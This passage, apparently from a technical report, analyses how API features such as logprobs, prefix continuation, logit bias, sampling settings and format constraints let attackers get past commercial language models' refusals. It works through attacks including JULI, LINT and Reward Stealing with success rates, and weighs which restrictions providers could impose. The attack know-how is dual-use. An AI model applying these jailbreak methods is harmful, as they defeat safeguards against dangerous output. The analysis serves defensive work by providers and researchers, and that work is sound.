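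Kaunismaa and colleagues found that a strong model's harmless answers can also improve an open-weight model permanently. They trained an unrestricted 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to harmless chemistry questions. This closed about 39% of the gap between the two models on the chemical-weapons tasks, under the more careful grading method. Training on answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus closed 71% of the same gap, still measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

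These routes need neither logprobs nor control over the reply, so an attacker who can use them gains less from steering. Refusals still keep something useful from the attacker. In a separate comparison, training on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harmful answers closed 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% for training on its harmless ones.

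## What partial log-probabilities give an attacker

To apply the guide formula exactly, an attacker needs the target model's score for every token in its vocabulary. An API that returns top-k logprobs gives scores for only the most likely tokens, usually no more than 20, from a vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000. The attacker can then use the formula only to rerank those tokens, unless they guess values for the rest.

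An attacker can rerank the visible tokens without losing accuracy, because log-probabilities preserve the differences between logits. Any two visible tokens end up with the same relative odds as they would under full access. Truncation only prevents the attacker from promoting tokens outside the list, so how well it protects a model depends on how often the tokens the attacker wants are missing.

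### When "Sure" is off the list

Suppose the target has a vocabulary of five tokens and the API returns the top two, "Sorry" and "The". The guides' ratios for "Sorry", "The" and "Sure" are the same as in the earlier worked example, and their ratios for the other two tokens are 1. The last three columns show the result of a full-strength correction.

| Token | Target | Guides' ratio | Every token visible | Top 2 only | Top 2 plus guesses |
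|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 90% | 0.0625 | 15.8% | 31.9% | 8.8% |
| The | 6% | 2.00 | 33.7% | 68.1% | 18.9% |
| Sure | 3% (hidden) | 5.67 | 47.7% | 0% | 53.4% |
| Well | 0.7% (hidden) | 1.00 | 2.0% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Teapot | 0.3% (hidden) | 1.00 | 0.8% | 0% | 9.4% |

When the attacker can see the log-probability of every token, the correction makes "Sure" the most likely opening. When only the top two are visible, the correction still cuts "Sorry" from 90% to 31.9%, but the probability moves to "The", which could begin an answer or a differently worded refusal.

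The last column uses the guess that Wang and colleagues chose for JULI, the attack in which a small network corrects the target's logprobs. Every hidden token gets the same value as the last token on the list, here 6%. No hidden token can be more likely than that, so the guess is never too low. It makes "Sure" a realistic candidate again, but it also raises "Teapot" from 0.8% to 9.4%.

A real vocabulary makes this side effect much worse. With 128,000 hidden tokens and a correction that raised only "Sure", the same guess would leave "Sure" with a probability of about 0.004%. The correction therefore has to push almost every hidden token far down. It also has to determine how the hidden tokens rank against each other, because they all start from the same value.

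### JULI with shorter lists

Wang and colleagues ran JULI against Llama 3 8B with log-probability lists of four different lengths, each time without access to the model's weights.

| Logprobs available | AdvBench: Info Score | AdvBench: full marks | MaliciousInstruct: Info Score | MaliciousInstruct: full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.39 | 3 of 520 | 0.29 | 0 of 100 |
| Top 5 | 2.21 | 65 of 520 | 1.67 | 9 of 100 |
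| Top 10 | 2.09 | 51 of 520 | 1.23 | 8 of 100 |
| Top 50 | 2.67 | 88 of 520 | 2.79 | 23 of 100 |
| Whole vocabulary | 3.05 | 117 of 520 | 2.83 | 17 of 100 |

With only the top five logprobs, the attack achieved 68% of the Info Score gain it had with the whole vocabulary on AdvBench, and 54% on MaliciousInstruct. The number of AdvBench replies with full marks fell more steeply, from 117 to 65. Wang and colleagues call the top-5 and whole-vocabulary scores comparable, which understates the loss, but the attack clearly still gained a lot from five tokens.

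Longer lists of logprobs generally helped, although lists of ten did worse than lists of five on both sets of requests, possibly by chance. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 2, two averages over 520 requests would often differ by 0.12, and a difference of 0.44 over 100 requests would not be very unusual. The experiment did not test lists of 20, the maximum that OpenAI and Google allow, or lists of zero, which would presumably disable JULI because its network has no other input.

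The network never sees the request, but a list of likely tokens carries some information about the text that produced it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) measured how well simple classifiers could use a model's highest logits to predict details of the input that the user had not asked about. With only the top 20 logits, the classifiers predicted many of these details better than chance, even when trained on as few as 100 examples. Better-than-chance accuracy can still be low, but the result makes it more plausible that a short list can indicate when and how to intervene.

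### How close the JULI test was to a real API

In these experiments, Wang and colleagues imposed the limits of an API on an open-weight target model. This is a fair way to measure the effect of a shorter list of log-probabilities, but it leaves out several obstacles that an attacker would face with a real API.

The paper describes training the network on the target's logprobs for the whole vocabulary, at every position of prepared replies, and mentions no separate training for the top-k tests. An attacker who could see only five logprobs could not collect the same data, so the top-5 scores may be too favourable. An API might also not return logprobs for text that the target did not write. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's API once returned logprobs for text supplied by the user, but that the company removed this option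 in 2023.

JULI also needs the API to continue an unfinished reply. For each token, the attack sends the request and the reply so far, reads the logprobs at the next position, chooses a token and adds it to the reply. A 200-token answer therefore takes 200 requests. Across these, the target has to process the original request 200 times, plus a total of about 20,000 tokens of partial replies. Wang and colleagues measured a running time of less than a second on their own hardware, but that does not include the delay or price of the API requests.

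Finally, the test did not include the filters that commercial providers place around their models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that JULI still falls short of jailbreaking models such as ChatGPT, because a content monitor can cut off a reply even after the attack has overcome the model's refusal. In their abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they repeat that the attack works on API models using only the top five logprobs, but they do not name a commercial model.

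### Forcing tokens from a short list

LINT, an earlier forced-token attack by Zhang, Shen and colleagues, did run on commercial models. When the target starts to refuse, LINT returns to the beginning of that sentence and has the target complete it from many different first tokens. A second model then selects the completion that best answers the request. By default, LINT considers the 1,000 most likely first tokens.

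Wang and colleagues say that LINT needs the top 500 tokens and is therefore not feasible with current APIs. The evidence in the original paper is more mixed, because it includes tests with only the top five tokens. These tests used 50 disallowed requests from a 2023 competition, and at least two of the researchers checked each reply that the classifiers marked as harmful. In the last column, the attack also supplied a short, agreeable opening for the reply.

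| Target | Tokens considered | LINT alone | LINT with a supplied opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 1,000 | 94% | 96% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50 | Not tested | 94% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5 | 8% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 5 | 76% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 | 5 | 46% | 92% |

For Llama 2 70B, cutting the list from 1,000 tokens to five stopped almost every LINT attack. The effect was much smaller for JULI on Llama 3 8B. One likely reason is that LINT can use only tokens in the list, whereas JULI assigns values to those outside it. The models and judges also differ, so the two results do not show how much protection a short list provides in general.

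The supplied opening raised the success rate from 8% to 66%, recovering most of the loss caused by the short list. After an agreeable opening, more of the useful tokens apparently rank in the top five.

GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and text-davinci-003, two older OpenAI models, were more vulnerable than Llama 2 with the same short list. Zhang, Shen and colleagues do not report how often these two models answered the requests without an attack, so part of the 76% and 46% may not be due to LINT. But the models did resist, since successful attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct needed between four and five interventions on average and about 36 queries, and those on text-davinci-003 needed 14 interventions and about 104 queries.

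The paper suggests that the attack did worse on text-davinci-003 because the model was less capable and knew less about harmful subjects. But the supplied opening doubled the attack's success rate to 92%, so a lack of knowledge cannot be the main reason. A more probable reason is that the model's five most likely tokens were often all different ways to begin a refusal.

It is harder to establish how far down the ranking the useful tokens lie. With 1,000 candidates, the lowest-ranked token that LINT forced in a successful reply from Llama 2 70B ranked about 247th on average. This exaggerates the depth an attacker needs, because LINT looks for the best of 1,000 completions rather than stopping at the first acceptable one. The 94% success rate with 50 candidates and a supplied opening shows that much shorter lists can be nearly as useful.

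### A harmless test on GPT-3.5

In their proxy-tuning paper, Liu and colleagues used a guide pair on a commercial model for a harmless purpose. They wanted GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer questions about news after September 2021, when its training data reportedly ended. The API returned only the top five logprobs and always started a new reply, so they could not insert a chosen token and have the model continue from it.

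They therefore chose a task that needed only a one-token answer. Each of about 3,500 news questions had four possible answers, labelled A to D. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on recent articles, then added the difference between its scores and the original model's to GPT-3.5's logprobs for the four letters. They took the letter with the highest total as the answer. Llama and GPT models split ordinary text into different tokens, but using single letters avoided most of this problem.

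GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. The gain is small, but the sample was large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. The articles had raised the small model's accuracy more, from 28.4% to 37.2%, so only about a quarter of its improvement in percentage points carried over to GPT-3.5. The test also favored the guide, because the researchers had searched for articles relevant to each question.

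A five-token list suits this task unusually well. GPT-3.5 put most of its probability on the four answer letters, and the researchers excluded only 1.8% of questions because none of the letters appeared on the list. For an open-ended reply, no one can specify the useful tokens in advance. The experiment shows that guide arithmetic can change a commercial model's answer using partial logprobs, but not that a guide could steer a whole reply through the same interface.

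### Reward Stealing on commercial models

Reward Stealing, the attack that subtracts an estimated safety reward, depends less on the length of the list than the other methods do. Qian and colleagues scored only ten candidate tokens at each step, fewer than a list of 20 would provide. Their results on open-weight models are therefore close to what the attack could achieve with a top-10 list, if the attacker could still choose each token.

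Qian and colleagues also tested a defence that restricts the target to its k most likely tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, the attack remained effective until k was so small that the generated text also became less varied. This is consistent with the attack's method, which looks for an alternative to refusal among the target's most likely tokens. The short candidate list may also help explain why so many of the attack's successful replies from resistant models contained little harmful information, though the paper does not test this.

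An appendix extends the attack to two OpenAI models that return top-k logprobs. The success rates come from phrase matching.

| Target | Requests | GCG | Reward Stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | AdvBench | 52.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | HarmBench | 35.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o | AdvBench | 10.2% | 18.7% |
| GPT-4o | HarmBench | 8.5% | 15.5% |

The attack did much worse on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so access to logprobs did not by itself determine the outcome. The appendix does not give k or the success rates without an attack. Some of GPT-4o's 18.7% could therefore be replies it would have given anyway, or refusals in unusual words.

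The harm grades for GPT-4o are also low, averaging 1.21 out of 5 over all replies on AdvBench. If each refusal received a 1, the successful replies averaged about 2.1, the same as weak-to-strong's successful replies on Llama 3.1 70B.

The average of 2.39 on HarmBench is too high for a 15.5% success rate. With every refusal graded 1, the average could not exceed 1.62, even if every success received the top grade. The score from a separate reward model was 1.29, so the paper may have swapped the two figures. In that case, the successful replies would average 2.9, which is more harmful than on AdvBench but still moderate.

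The appendix also has a more basic gap: it doesn't explain how the attack inserted its chosen tokens into a reply. According to the appendix, the attack relied only on the exposed logprobs, but an attacker cannot change a reply just by reading logprobs. For this reason, Liu and colleagues could not steer more than one token of GPT-3.5's reply. Without an explanation, the results are weak evidence about what top-k logprobs alone make possible.

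### Recovering the probabilities that an API hides

One request reveals the log-probabilities of only the top k tokens. When an API also accepts a logit bias, a user can send the same text repeatedly with different biases and work out the probabilities of tokens outside the top k.

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) developed a method for this in *Language Model Inversion*, which studied a different risk. They wanted to reconstruct hidden text, such as the system prompts that companies often keep secret, from a model's next-token probabilities. With the full distribution from Llama 2 7B, their system recovered 27% of hidden prompts word for word. Much of the useful information was in very unlikely tokens, which a top-k list omits. Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025) later improved the reconstruction in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* by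 using probabilities from several steps of a reply.

The hot-drinks example shows how a logit bias exposes a hidden token. Tea, coffee and cocoa have logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the API shows only the top two. If the user adds 5 to cocoa's logit, the new list contains cocoa and tea, and cocoa's logprob is 3 higher than tea's. Subtracting the added 5 reveals that cocoa's original logit is 2 below tea's. In general, for a hidden token h, a visible reference token r and a bias B applied to h,

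z(h) − z(r) = logprob_biased(h) − logprob_biased(r) − B

The reference token takes up one place on the list, so a request can reveal k − 1 hidden tokens. Carlini and colleagues worked this out in 2024, as did Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). Both groups used the recovered numbers to learn about the internal structure of commercial models, not to jailbreak them. Carlini and colleagues extracted the entire final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20.

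Hiding more of the logprobs slows recovery but does not prevent it. If the API returns only the most likely token and its logprob, a user can lower cocoa's logit by 1 and see tea's probability rise from 66.5% to 70.5%. From the size of that rise, the user can calculate that cocoa's original probability was 9.0%. If the API returns no logprobs, the user can raise cocoa's bias until cocoa replaces tea as the output at a temperature of zero. This happens at a bias of 2, which is the gap between the two tokens' logits.

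Carlini and colleagues measured the cost and accuracy of these approaches. More bits of precision mean a closer match to the true value.

| What the API returns | Queries per recovered logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 logprobs | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top 1 logprob, with only two permitted bias values | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| No logprobs, most efficient method | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Removing logprobs while keeping the logit bias thus raised the number of queries about fifteenfold, which is a real obstacle for someone who wants the whole distribution. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that recovering it for one position in one text would take 25,000 requests to a top-5 API with a vocabulary of 100,000. If the provider's servers give slightly different answers to identical requests, as OpenAI's did, the estimate rises to 133,000.

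The structure of language models makes it possible to recover a full distribution with far fewer requests. A model computes its logits from a much shorter list of internal numbers, perhaps 4,096 of them for a vocabulary of 100,000, so the logits follow fixed patterns. If coffee's logit were always halfway between those of tea and cocoa, for example, anyone who knew two of the three could calculate the third. According to Finlayson and colleagues, a user who had learned a real model's patterns from a few thousand complete distributions could recover each new distribution with about 800 requests.

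Recovering the distribution at every position of a 200-token reply would still take about 160,000 requests, or five million without the shortcut. A guide attack would take fewer, because the guide needs to change only a few positions and the attacker would not need most of the 100,000 probabilities at each one, so a small k gives less protection than these totals suggest. When a logit bias is available, the published value of k is therefore a poor measure of how much an API exposes.

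These calculations apply to the interfaces of early 2024, which OpenAI and Google both changed after Carlini and colleagues disclosed the problem. The calculations also require the logit bias. Without it, a user can still estimate probabilities by sampling many replies and counting the tokens, but rare tokens need very large samples, since a token with a probability of 0.1% would appear only about once in a thousand replies.

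### Logprobs as a score for prompt search

Logprobs can also help an attacker who has no control over the reply. Many automated jailbreaks repeatedly reword a request to find a version that the target will answer. When the API returns only text, most attempts end in the same refusal, so the attacker has little indication of whether the search is making progress.

A logprob can show an attacker that a change to the prompt made compliance more likely. Suppose one change raises the probability that the response opens with "Sure" from 0.1% to 0.4%. The model will almost certainly still refuse, but the search can keep the change and build on it. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) describes a random search that kept the changes that made an agreeable opening more likely.

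This use of logprobs involves no guide model and does not change the target's distribution for a given prompt. It needs the log-probability of only one token at the start of the reply, though that token has to be on the list the API returns. Preventing users from inserting tokens would therefore block a guide attack but not this kind of search.

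## Control over the next token: supplied prefixes, logit bias and sampling settings

Logprobs show an attacker which tokens the target might write next, but reading them does not change its output. Suppose the target opens with "Sorry" and the guide's correction favours "Sure". The attacker can calculate the corrected probabilities and still receive a refusal, because the provider's server has already sampled "Sorry" and will continue from it. The correction has an effect only if "Sure" is in the text that the target continues.

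An API returns logprobs for the reply that the target is writing, so control over the reply also determines which logprobs an attacker can read. In the JULI paper, Wang and colleagues found that, for several models, over 85% of the tokens in prepared harmful answers were among the model's five most likely tokens. But that figure applies only when the model already has the preceding part of the answer. A user who cannot supply that part never sees those probabilities.

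Prefix continuation is far more precise than the other three kinds of write access. It lets a user choose a different token at every point in the reply, while logit bias, sampling settings and format constraints each apply one rule to the whole reply.

### Prefix continuation

Prefix continuation works only if the API treats the supplied text as an unfinished reply. If the API treats it as a finished message, the model starts a new reply and may refuse. A user who adds one token per request can apply the guide formula exactly, but writing the opening of the reply in advance and supplying it in a single request is a much simpler attack.

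Struppek and colleagues tested such openings on 50 open-weight models from six developers, using 179 requests. A separate unrestricted model wrote most of the openings without seeing the target's probabilities, so this was a crude form of guidance. The most effective single kind of opening succeeded for 74% of requests on GLM-4.7 and for over 90% on Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and two other large models. Qwen3-Next Thinking was more resistant, but at least one of the 23 kinds worked for 75% of requests. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones, and in one family they were less resistant.

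The study also sent each request 115 times without an opening, to match the total number of attempts. DeepSeek-R1 still gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. For that model, the supplied opening mostly reduced the number of attempts needed. Kimi-K2-Thinking refused far more consistently without an opening, so the attack's high success rate with one is better evidence of what prefix continuation adds.

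*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared adding text at the end of the request with adding it at the start of the reply, and found that attacks generally worked better with text at the start of the reply. Supplying this text raised attack success rates 3.4-fold on average. That ratio is hard to interpret without the original rates, since a rise from 2% to 6.8% and one from 25% to 85% are both 3.4-fold. The comparison between positions is more informative because it separates the effect of controlling part of the reply from the effect of influencing it through the request.

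A fuller version of the JULI paper compares a fixed opening with token-by-token guidance on two of Google's commercial models. JULI used prefix continuation and the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. The table shows Info Scores on AdvBench requests and includes, for comparison, a Llama model tested under simulated API limits.

| Target | No attack | Fixed opening | JULI |
|---|---|---|---|
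| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.02 | 1.29 | 1.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.06 | 1.21 | 3.19 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2.21 |

These are the clearest results for a guide-style attack on commercial models, though they apply only where a provider offers prefix continuation. JULI's guidance added little to the score from the fixed opening alone on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but more than doubled it on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wang and colleagues suggest that JULI gets more from Pro because Pro contains more knowledge. But the two models scored about the same with the fixed opening alone, so part of the difference may come from how well the correction network worked on each. Wang and colleagues also tried a longer opening, which did slightly worse than the short one, although Struppek and colleagues had found that naming the subject helped.

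### Steering a model that returns only text

The attack that Wang, Li and colleagues published in September 2026 requires an API that continues a supplied prefix and lets the user request many random continuations of the same text. It estimates the target's next-token probabilities from those samples, without using logprobs, and a small network like JULI's then corrects the estimates.

Estimates from samples are rough because unlikely tokens often don't appear. In 50 draws, a token with a probability of 1% is missed about 60% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.1% about 95% of the time. The attack therefore has to assign some probability to tokens it has not seen. The researchers compared several ways of doing this on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model whose real logprobs they could also obtain. Both scores in the table are averages over 100 AdvBench requests and have a maximum of 5.

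| Source of the probabilities | Harm score | Info Score |
|---|---|---|
| Real logprobs | 4.06 | 3.08 |
| Samples, with gaps filled by a small Qwen3 model | 3.90 | 2.83 |
| Samples, with gaps filled by a small Gemma 3 model | 3.38 | 2.39 |
| Samples, with gaps filled by a small SmolLM2 model | 3.02 | 2.12 |
| Samples, with an equal share added for every token | 3.03 | 2.16 |
| Samples, with a minimal allowance for unseen tokens | 1.50 | 1.26 |

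Hiding the logprobs weakened the attack but did not stop it. When the attack added an equal share for every token, it kept about 70% of the Info Score it achieved with real logprobs. Using a small model from the target's own family recovered most of the rest. With 100 requests, the harm score for that version was too close to the real-logprob result to tell the two apart reliably.

Unlike an unsafe guide, the small Qwen3 model predicts which words the target is likely to use, while the correction network changes the choice among them. The small model needs to resemble the target, since the SmolLM2 model did no better than equal shares and the Gemma model did only somewhat better. An attacker would therefore benefit most against an API model with a small open-weight relative. The researchers tested this only on Qwen3-32B, whose relatives are public.

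The main comparison was between the attack and four others that only change the request. It used equal shares and tested four models through APIs: GLM-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Kimi-K2.5. Testing each model on three collections of requests, with two scores for each collection, gave 24 comparisons. The text-only attack had the highest average in 20 of them.

Most of these leads were small. On three of the four models, the attack's largest lead over its best rival was 0.35 points, and several were below 0.1. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, it led by 0.47 to 1.86 points. The Kimi-K2.5 results are especially uncertain because all 18 scores for three of the rival attacks are multiples of 0.05, as they would be if the researchers had tried those attacks on only 20 requests.

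The rival attacks also had less access, because none of them could supply part of the reply. The comparison does not test a fixed opening by itself, although one had produced much of JULI's effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. It is therefore unclear how much of JULI's advantage came from having the model continue a supplied prefix and how much from estimating and correcting probabilities. The comparison also omits the unattacked models' scores, so it does not show how much harmful content JULI added.

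The full version of the attack made about 4,000 API calls per reply on Gemini 3.5 Flash, or 50 for each of up to 80 tokens. The selective version, which corrected about one position in twenty, averaged 283 calls, but its harm score was slightly lower. A simpler selective version used 448 calls and had an even lower harm score. These counts exclude the calls needed to collect training data for the correction network, which the researchers trained separately for each target.

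Eighty tokens is about 60 words, enough to begin an answer but too few for detailed technical instructions. At the same rate, the full version would need 20,000 calls for a 400-token reply, and each later call would have to process more text. The selective version might scale better, but that depends on how often the target starts to refuse again later in a long answer. The study did not test this.

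Gemini 3.5 Flash graded all the replies, including its own, and the attack had its largest leads when Gemini was the target. Gemini also graded the rival attacks on that target, so its role as judge need not have favoured one method, but a second judge or human ratings would make the result more convincing. The researchers also rejected samples that contained hidden reasoning, so the scores are weak evidence about models that reason before they answer. Within these limits, the study supports the researchers' conclusion that withholding logprobs may not be enough when an API still allows repeated sampling and prefix continuation.

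### Logit bias

A logit bias and a guide's correction both add numbers to the target's logits, but a logit bias stays the same for the whole reply, so it can't match a correction that changes at every token.

Suppose a target model opens with "Sorry" 90% of the time, "Sure" 8% and "The" 2%. Adding 3 to the logit of "Sure" raises its probability to 64%. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.5% at a later position, the same bias raises it to 9%, so the model may repeat the word. OpenAI's help page on logit bias addresses such repetition in an example about reheating soup, advising a smaller bias if the model repeats "microwave" too often.

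Banning words is also imprecise. According to the same page, a word with a bias of −100 can still appear with different capitalisation or as a sequence of other tokens, and a bias on part of a word affects other words that contain it. The model can also choose a synonym, so discouraging "pot" may lead it to recommend a saucepan. Refusals can be worded in many ways, so banning "Sorry" would not remove the model's tendency to refuse.

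Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, studied how much a single fixed list of biases can achieve in harmless tasks. They started from the same trade-off between reward and closeness to the original model that describes safety training. The ideal correction depends on the request and the reply so far. A fixed list can match it only if the ideal correction follows the same pattern everywhere, and the guaranteed improvement shrinks as the pattern varies:

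gain in average reward ≥ (V/R) × (1 − exp(−R/τ)) − R × ε × √(T/8)

Here V is how much the original model's reward varies between replies to the same request, R is the maximum reward, and τ sets how closely the new model must stay to the original. T is the number of tokens in the reply, and ε is the largest distance between the fixed list and the ideal correction at any point.

For a 200-token reply with a reward of either 0 or 1, V is at most 0.25 and the last term equals 5ε, so the guarantee disappears once ε reaches 0.05. In the first worked example of the guide formula, the full-strength correction lowered the logit of "Sorry" by 2.8 and raised that of "Sure" by 1.7. This kind of correction is large at the opening and close to zero through most of the answer, so no fixed list of biases could come within 0.05 of it everywhere. A fixed bias might still work, since the formula gives only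 a minimum improvement, but the theory does not guarantee that it would.

The practical gains were also small. A learned list raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on competition mathematics from 30.3% to 33.1%. When the researchers aimed for shorter answers, the average length fell from 941 tokens to 864, while conventional fine-tuning reduced it to 466. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a fixed bias can encourage behaviors such as formatting and stopping but cannot adapt to the context or supply missing reasoning.

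Their lists covered the entire vocabulary, which a commercial API may not allow. Carlini and colleagues reported in 2024 that OpenAI's API accepted biases for at most 300 tokens. Only 1.3% of the biases in the learned list for accuracy were large by the researchers' definition, but that is still about 1,700 tokens in a vocabulary of 128,000.

Logit bias is most precise when the reply is a single token. For example, *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) describes a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged whether statements were true or false. The researchers gave every candidate answer a bias of 100 and limited the reply to one token. The equal biases excluded other tokens without changing the candidates' relative odds.

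A guide model could choose one token by changing the logit biases, but to choose the next, it would need the API to continue from that token. If the API continues from supplied prefixes, an attacker can add the token as text instead. Logit bias therefore adds little control over such an API, though an attacker can still use it to work out probabilities that the API hides.

### Temperature and top-p

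Temperature and top-p make unlikely tokens in general more or less likely, so an attacker cannot use them to apply a guide's preferences for particular tokens. With these settings, the attacker can only raise the randomness, repeat the request and hope that one of the replies answers it instead of refusing.

Setting the temperature too high can make a compliant answer less likely. Suppose "Sorry" has a probability of 89%, "Sure" 8% and "The" 2%, and 10,000 irrelevant tokens share the remaining 1% equally. At a temperature of 2, each probability becomes proportional to its square root. The irrelevant tokens then take 88% of the total, and "Sure" falls to 2.5%. If the software discards the 10,000 tokens before applying the temperature, as top-p and similar methods can, "Sure" rises to 21%.

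In the best-known attack of this kind, Huang, Gupta and colleagues varied the sampling settings of open-weight models until the models answered requests they normally refused (*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, 2023). Zhao and colleagues later tried the method on Llama 2 chat models with AdvBench requests, varying the temperature, top-p or top-k (which keeps only the k most likely tokens). The table shows success rates, measured by phrase matching, and average GPT-4 grades out of 5.

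| Setting varied | Llama 2 13B: success | Llama 2 13B: grade | Llama 2 70B: success | Llama 2 70B: grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 94.0% | 2.43 | 80.3% | 1.75 |
| Top-k | 95.9% | 2.64 | 61.9% | 1.13 |
| Top-p | 94.8% | 2.57 | 61.3% | 1.23 |

The success rates greatly overstate the harm, especially for the larger model. Assuming each refusal scored 1, the 70-billion-parameter model's successful replies under top-k averaged only about 1.2. Most of them avoided the usual refusal phrases but contained nothing harmful.

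The method's inventors reported that it fails against targets with a system prompt. This is a serious weakness for attacks on finished products, because their operators can add one. A system prompt offers less protection in an API that lets customers write or omit it themselves.

In recent tests on newer models, random sampling made refusals less consistent, but higher temperatures did not reliably increase the number of harmful answers. *The Instability of Safety* tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model replied to every request 20 times, at temperatures from 0 to 1. For 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, the replies did not all receive the same label of refusal, partial answer or full answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with inconsistent replies rose from 5.1% at a temperature of 0 to 23.6% at 1. Yet across the four models,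 full answers were least common (3.0%) at a temperature of 1.

Much of the inconsistency concerned borderline requests. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies received the same label. This was true of 89.3% of the requests for copyrighted material and none of the 15 self-harm requests. A single overall rate would therefore exaggerate how easily repeated sampling produces the most dangerous kinds of answer.

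Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, sampled replies from seven open-weight models, including recent Qwen and Gemma releases, at temperatures up to 2, with cut-offs that keep the text readable. When a model's most likely reply was a refusal, a random sample was also a refusal 91.9% of the time on average. But for 14.5% to 38.2% of those requests, depending on the model, at least one of ten samples was coherent and did not refuse.

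If every request had the same 8.1% chance of getting a reply without a refusal on each attempt, about 57% of requests would get at least one such reply in ten attempts. The observed shares are much lower, partly because some replies without a refusal were unreadable text and probably also because the failures clustered on certain requests. A coherent reply that does not refuse may also be harmless, and some refused requests were themselves harmless. The figures measure how often refusals persist, so they cannot serve as attack success rates.

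The same study proposes a remedy in which the software first generates the start of the most likely reply and checks whether it is a refusal. If it is, the user receives that refusal. Otherwise, the software discards it and samples normally. This preserved refusals 98.3% of the time and added only 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical delay for other requests. Providers can therefore offer high temperatures without weakening refusals as much, but the remedy does not block harmful requests that the model's most likely reply would answer.

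### Output-format constraints

Format constraints set the probability of every invalid token to zero, as *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) explains. In the hot-drinks example, a template that allows only "coffee" or "cocoa" removes "tea" and raises coffee to 73% and cocoa to 27%, without changing their relative odds. If the template allows only one token, that token becomes certain, however unlikely it was before.

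A strict template can therefore determine exact words, much like a supplied prefix, while one with free-text fields leaves most of the wording to the model. The user writes the template before the reply begins, so a guide that responds to the target's choices at each step cannot work through a single template.

Constraints can weaken refusals even without a guide model. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) reports that even ordinary programming-language grammars can lead models to write malicious code. The grammar limits the possible replies without changing the request or the model's weights. A refusal in plain English is not valid code, so the grammar may exclude the model's usual way of declining, unless the API gives refusals precedence. The model might still decline in a comment or return code that does nothing, if the grammar allows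 it.

*When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) treats the template as a way to control the model's output that is separate from the request. A provider that checks only the request for harmful content could miss an attack made through the template, so it needs to check both.

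## Which interface restrictions help and what they cost

Providers could withdraw any of these features, but honest customers use all of them. The table shows what each feature gives a guide model, how strong the evidence is, what a restriction would remove and who would be worse off.

| Feature | What a guide model gains | Evidence | What a restriction removes | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
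| Full logits | Exact scores to correct at every token | Strong on open-weight models | The exact guide formula | Researchers who study uncertainty |
| Top-k logprobs | Scores for the likeliest tokens | Moderate, with few commercial tests | The clearest signal, though users can still sample | Classifier builders, evaluators and auditors |
| Logprobs that reflect logit bias | Fast recovery of hidden scores | Strong for recovery, none for a complete guided reply | The fast route to hidden scores | Few people, mainly those adjusting their own biases |
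| Logit bias | Slow recovery of hidden scores, and one fixed push on the whole reply | Strong for recovery, weak for steering | The known methods of exact recovery | Publishers that ban words, and developers who limit answers to set labels |
| Prefix continuation | A way to place each corrected token in the reply | Strong on open-weight models, moderate on commercial ones | Token-by-token guidance and ready-made openings | Developers who fix a reply's format or resume an unfinished one |
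| Sampling settings | More or less randomness, but no choice of token | Weak and mixed | Some accidental answers | People who need consistent data or varied drafts |
| Format constraints | Fixed wording, set before the reply begins | Some for weakened refusals, none for guides | Templates that leave no room to refuse | Software that reads replies as data |
| Unlimited repeated sampling | Rough estimates of hidden probabilities | Moderate, from a study that also used prefixes | Cheap estimates and repeated attempts | Evaluators, and people who pick the best of several replies |

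### Why combinations matter more than single features

A guide needs to read the target's token probabilities (logprobs) and insert its chosen token into the reply. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, JULI did both and more than doubled the Info Score of a fixed opening, which only inserts text. Reading logprobs without changing the reply would have gained nothing. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, adding logprobs helped much less, and a provider may not know in advance how much they would help on its own model.

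Refusing requests that combine two features affects fewer customers than withdrawing either one. If one customer in 20 used each feature, and the two uses were unrelated, only one in 400 would use both. Carlini and colleagues found that their method of extracting a model's final layer was ten times cheaper when they could use logit bias and logprobs together. They suggested allowing either in a request, but not both. In 2023, OpenAI similarly stopped customers from combining logprobs with an option that repeated their own text, but kept each option available by itself.

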